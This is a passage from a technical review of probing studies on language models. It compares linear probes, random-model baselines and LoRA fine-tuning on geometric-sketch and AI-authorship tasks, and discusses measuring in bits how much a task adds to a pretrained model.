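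The probe averages the hidden states over each shape's tokens and joins the two averages. The study also has a second task, discussed below, about the sketch as a whole. The macro-F1 scores for Llama-3.1-8B, with thousands of training examples per class, were:

| System | Relation between two shapes | Status of the whole sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Linear classifier on the raw numbers | 0.372 | 0.384 |
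| Boosted decision trees on the raw numbers | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe, randomly initialised model | 0.531 | 0.681 |
| Linear probe, pretrained model | 0.717 | 0.728 |
| Pretrained model's own answer | 0.141 | not tested |

For relations, $N - R$ is 0.159. A random network can help because the relations are not linear in the coordinates. Two lines are parallel when $\Delta x_1 \Delta y_2 = \Delta x_2 \Delta y_1$, and a linear classifier can't multiply its inputs. An untrained transformer mixes them non-linearly into thousands of new features, and some weighted sum of those will be closer to the right answer. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the linear classifier gets numbers and the model gets digits.)

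Pretraining adds another 0.186. Across all eight pretrained models, which have 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, the gain over a random copy was between 0.174 and 0.220. These gains are slightly inflated, since Liang and colleagues compared the two at the layer where the pretrained model did best and used only one random copy of each architecture. Part of the gain also depends on the order in which the shapes appear in the text. When the order was shuffled, Llama's score fell to about 0.610, still above the random copy's score with the order intact. On a second dataset, the gain was 0.118 to 0.160 in the three models they tried.

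Decision trees, which are more flexible than a linear classifier, reach 0.697 on the raw input with no language model. The pretrained model leads a linear classifier on the raw input by 0.345, but it leads the trees by only 0.020. The raw input already contained the relation, and pretraining put it in a form that a linear classifier can use.

Llama's own answers scored 0.141, barely better than guessing. The prompt ends with an unfinished line that names the two shapes, and the model's answer is whichever of the eight relations has the most likely first token. The other models scored between 0.028 and 0.344, and Mistral-7B chose "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Calibration raised Llama's score to 0.265, so a bias toward certain words explains part of the failure. Four solved examples raised Qwen2.5-3B's score only from 0.089 to 0.138, but four examples can cover at most half of the eight classes.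 The study tried just one prompt format, and a better one might have narrowed the gap further.

### The same task with 400 labels

A probe trained on thousands of examples has a large advantage over a model that has seen none. Liang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 50 labelled pairs per class and also used these to fine-tune three models with LoRA:

| System | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
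|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer, no labels | 0.089 | 0.141 | 0.129 |
| Trees on the raw numbers | 0.484 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Linear probe, frozen model | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.624 |
| Own answer after LoRA | 0.637 | 0.680 | 0.699 |

LoRA improved Llama's answers by 0.539. The trees, trained on the same 400 labels without a language model, scored 0.334 above Llama's original answers, which is 62% of that improvement. The frozen probe scored 0.486 above them, or 90%. *TART* would count nearly all of the improvement as "reasoning", but the labels alone could account for well over half of it.

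The pretrained model clearly reduces the need for labels. Its probe leads the trees by 0.152 with 400 labels but by only 0.020 with the full data, as the strong form of the feature extraction view predicts. The study doesn't report results for a randomly initialized model at 400 labels, so it's unclear how much of the 0.152 comes from pretraining and how much from the architecture.

The last gap of 0.053, between the probe and LoRA, is harder to attribute. LoRA changes the hidden states as well as the answer, and Liang and colleagues warn that its success doesn't show that fine-tuning left the representation unchanged and only changed how the model used it. They did not probe the models again after fine-tuning.

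### The status of a whole sketch

The other task is to classify a whole sketch as under-, well- or over-constrained, which roughly means whether its shapes can still move. Llama's probe scores 0.728 on this, a little higher than on relations. From the two pretrained scores alone, the model would seem to represent both properties about equally well.

The randomly initialised copy scores 0.681, so pretraining adds only 0.047. In the other models it adds 0.041 to 0.051. Counting the shapes scores 0.419 and trees on the raw numbers score 0.695, so most of the answer can be predicted from simple properties of the input. The labels may make this easier, because they come from a rule that counts constraints without checking whether any are redundant.

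In every model tested, pretraining helps more with relations than with status, by 0.128 to 0.169, and adjusting for the different number of classes hardly changes the gap. Interpreting a high probe score therefore requires a separate random baseline for each task, even when the model, the texts and the type of probe are the same.

### Patching and steering the shapes

Liang and colleagues also intervened on the hidden states of three models. For patching, they added strong noise to the input vectors of one shape and kept the 127 to 147 cases per model in which this changed the probe's prediction. They then reset that shape's hidden state at one layer to its value from the run without noise and let the computation continue. This brought back the original prediction in 75% to 84% of cases at layer 4 and in 44% to 58% at the layer the probe reads.

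These figures are little evidence of whether the model uses the relation, because they measure the probe's prediction and not the model's answer. Some recovery is also inevitable at the probe's own layer, where patching replaces half of the probe's input with a clean copy. When patching fails there, it is probably because noise has already spread to the other shape's states.

To steer the model's answers, the team added the average difference between "parallel" pairs and unrelated pairs to the hidden states of both shapes. Even at the largest strength, this changed at most 7% of answers to "parallel", about the same as random directions (up to 8%). Steering changed no answers about a sketch's status to the intended class. In Llama, the strongest steering at layer 4 changed 87.5% of the answers about relations, but almost never to the intended one. Steering may have failed because the model's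 answers hardly tracked the relation even without it.

### How much must one add to a pretrained model?

The 400-label result suggests that the question can also be approached by measuring how many bits must be added to a model to make it do a task. If the model already contains most of what the task needs, a small addition should be enough.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, do this for a well-known claim, that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it a format. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score when it can use the model:

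$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{\pi} \{\text{length}(\pi) : \text{score}(\pi, \theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program $\pi$ may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, so all three are measured in the same unit. Nobody can compute the minimum, but any working program gives an upper bound on it.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) brought the pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. More than half of that program must be the Python script that runs the model. Pretrained models without such help scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A randomly initialised Olmo3-7B scored at most 1.1% with a program of any length, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. The program by itself therefore doesn't contain the arithmetic.

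But short programs were not always enough to reach a model's best score. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits, and SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. Post-training made the skill easier to access, but its data included training problems from GSM8K, so it may well also have taught some of the skill.

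The most awkward result for the feature extraction view came from retraining only the output layer, the closest thing here to fitting a linear head. The resulting programs were neither short nor accurate. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that knowledge doesn't have to be linearly encoded to count as already present. That seems right for maths problems, where the model has to write out many steps, but it also means their results can't support a claim about linear heads.

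Even smaller additions can improve a model. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 76% to 91% by using reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. These numbers scale fixed random changes to the model's weight matrices. Training on worked solutions instead raised the score only to 83%, and needed 100 to 1,000 times as many parameters to match reinforcement learning.

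Some of this gain may come from format. In another table, Morris and colleagues list the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure taken from a different study. The model had also already gone through instruction tuning and may have seen similar problems. Format is a less likely explanation for AMC23, a set of competition problems, where training 13 parameters raised the score from 30.0% to 54.5%. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar pattern more generally. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

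### Counting the bits that a model takes from its labels

The labels are an addition too. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start from the code length that Voita and Titov used and subtract the bits that the finished model would still need:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 P_{i-1}(y_i) \;-\; n L$$

Here $P_{i-1}$ is the model after training on the first $i-1$ labels, and $L$ is the average number of bits per new label after training. In the earlier example with 1,600 reviews, the better probe used 610 bits in total. If it needs 0.3 bits per label after training, it has absorbed $610 - 480 = 130$ bits. Arbitrary labels give about zero, because each takes 1 bit both during and after training.

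The number of bits needed to specify a task depends on how many candidate rules the model makes available. If a model already computes 1,000 yes-or-no properties of a text, and the task is to report one of them or its opposite, there are 2,000 candidate rules, and 11 well-chosen labels can single out the right one. With 4,096 features and no such shortlist, most new texts remain ambiguous until there are around 8,000 labels, by Cover's theorem. Donoway and colleagues add that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty if it rules out every candidate but one. This takes some luck, because a yes-or-no label can't provide more than one bit on average.

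*Bits That Count* applies the measure to real models on tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension. It reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one, and that a few bits from one example are enough in many cases.

However, a small number of bits doesn't settle where the task knowledge sits. In the example with 2,000 rules, the model computed the right property before anyone labelled a text, but only the labels determined that this property was the task.

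### Three readings of the same scores

There are at least three ways to interpret a good probe and a poor answer that improves with fine-tuning.

- The model has stored the task knowledge, and training only changes how the model reads it out. Probe scores should then hardly change during fine-tuning, and a probe should also work on new kinds of text.
- The model has stored ingredients, and the labels define the task by selecting and weighting them. A probe should then do well on texts like its training data, while labels from another source may select something different.
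- Fine-tuning builds part of the knowledge. Probes trained on the same labels should then do better on the fine-tuned model than on the original.

*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) gives evidence for pure readout. LoRA made Qwen3-VL 8B answer questions about diagrams more accurately, while probes on its hidden states scored about the same as before. In the earlier tests on document images, fine-tuning likewise improved the answers more than the probe scores. But an unchanged probe score is weak evidence that the features are unchanged, because a linear probe can miss changes in the non-linear steps. *TuCo* (2025) recounts an older result that fine-tuning on synthetic tasks puts a thin "wrapper" around existing abilities, and that further fine-tuning easily removes the wrapper. Part of the theory in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) assumes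 pure readout, in the form of a trainable linear layer on a fixed encoder, so that part can't test it.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions. In one task, which used statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," probes could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training fixed this.

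To locate the repair, Laubrock copied hidden states between the base and post-trained versions of four models. From the middle layers on, copying the states of the tokens *after* the statement transferred the repair. At earlier layers the statement's own states also contributed, strongly in one of the four models. Most of the repair was therefore in the readout, which involves more than a new set of weights on the last hidden state, since the tokens after the statement use information from it over many layers.

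### Labels that choose the direction

Results on Laubrock's main task support the view that labels define the task. The task was to classify German texts as written by a person or an AI. Scores are in $d'$, which is zero at chance and negative when a judge ranks the texts the wrong way round. On short chat messages, probes had a median $d'$ of 1.35, but a classifier using word frequencies reached 1.73, so the probes may have detected only vocabulary and style.

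In the Gemma and Qwen models tested, a probe trained on newspaper articles scored about −0.5 on the chats. Features that indicate AI writing in news evidently indicate human writing in chats. This result would not be expected if the models stored a single concept of AI authorship and the news probe measured it.

Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 judgments of who wrote a news article. Adding correct judgments improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chats, where the answers followed a probe trained on news in the base model. Probes on the text itself changed little. The base model already had the relevant information, and the added labels determined how the fine-tuned model used it, even on the chats, where this produced wrong answers.

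This result doesn't hold for every task. Authorship is a loose category whose signs differ between kinds of text, while the truth of a simple statement is the same property wherever it appears. Sentiment probably falls between the two. The sentiment neuron needed little more than a threshold, but the class averages of Hidden Calibration transferred well only between restaurant and laptop reviews.

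### Does fine-tuning build anything?

Several results suggest that further training changes the model's features. LoRA beat the frozen probe by 0.026 to 0.075, with identical labels, in all three models that named relations between shapes. *TART* probed models before and after fine-tuning and attributed about a quarter of the gain to better features. In the one model where the statement's own hidden states accounted for much of the repair, post-training had evidently changed how the model represents the statement.

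None of this proves that the knowledge was new. A fine-tuned model can beat a linear probe by combining existing features non-linearly, as in the sarcasm example. On the kernel view, even a change to every weight may only reweight quantities that the original model already supplies. Distinguishing new features from existing ones would require three additions to the shapes experiment: linear and non-linear probes before and after LoRA, the same probes on a random model with 400 labels, and LoRA on that random model. If non-linear probes on the original model matched LoRA, the features were probably there before. If they did worse than LoRA, and both kinds of probe improved after it, fine-tuning probably created new features.
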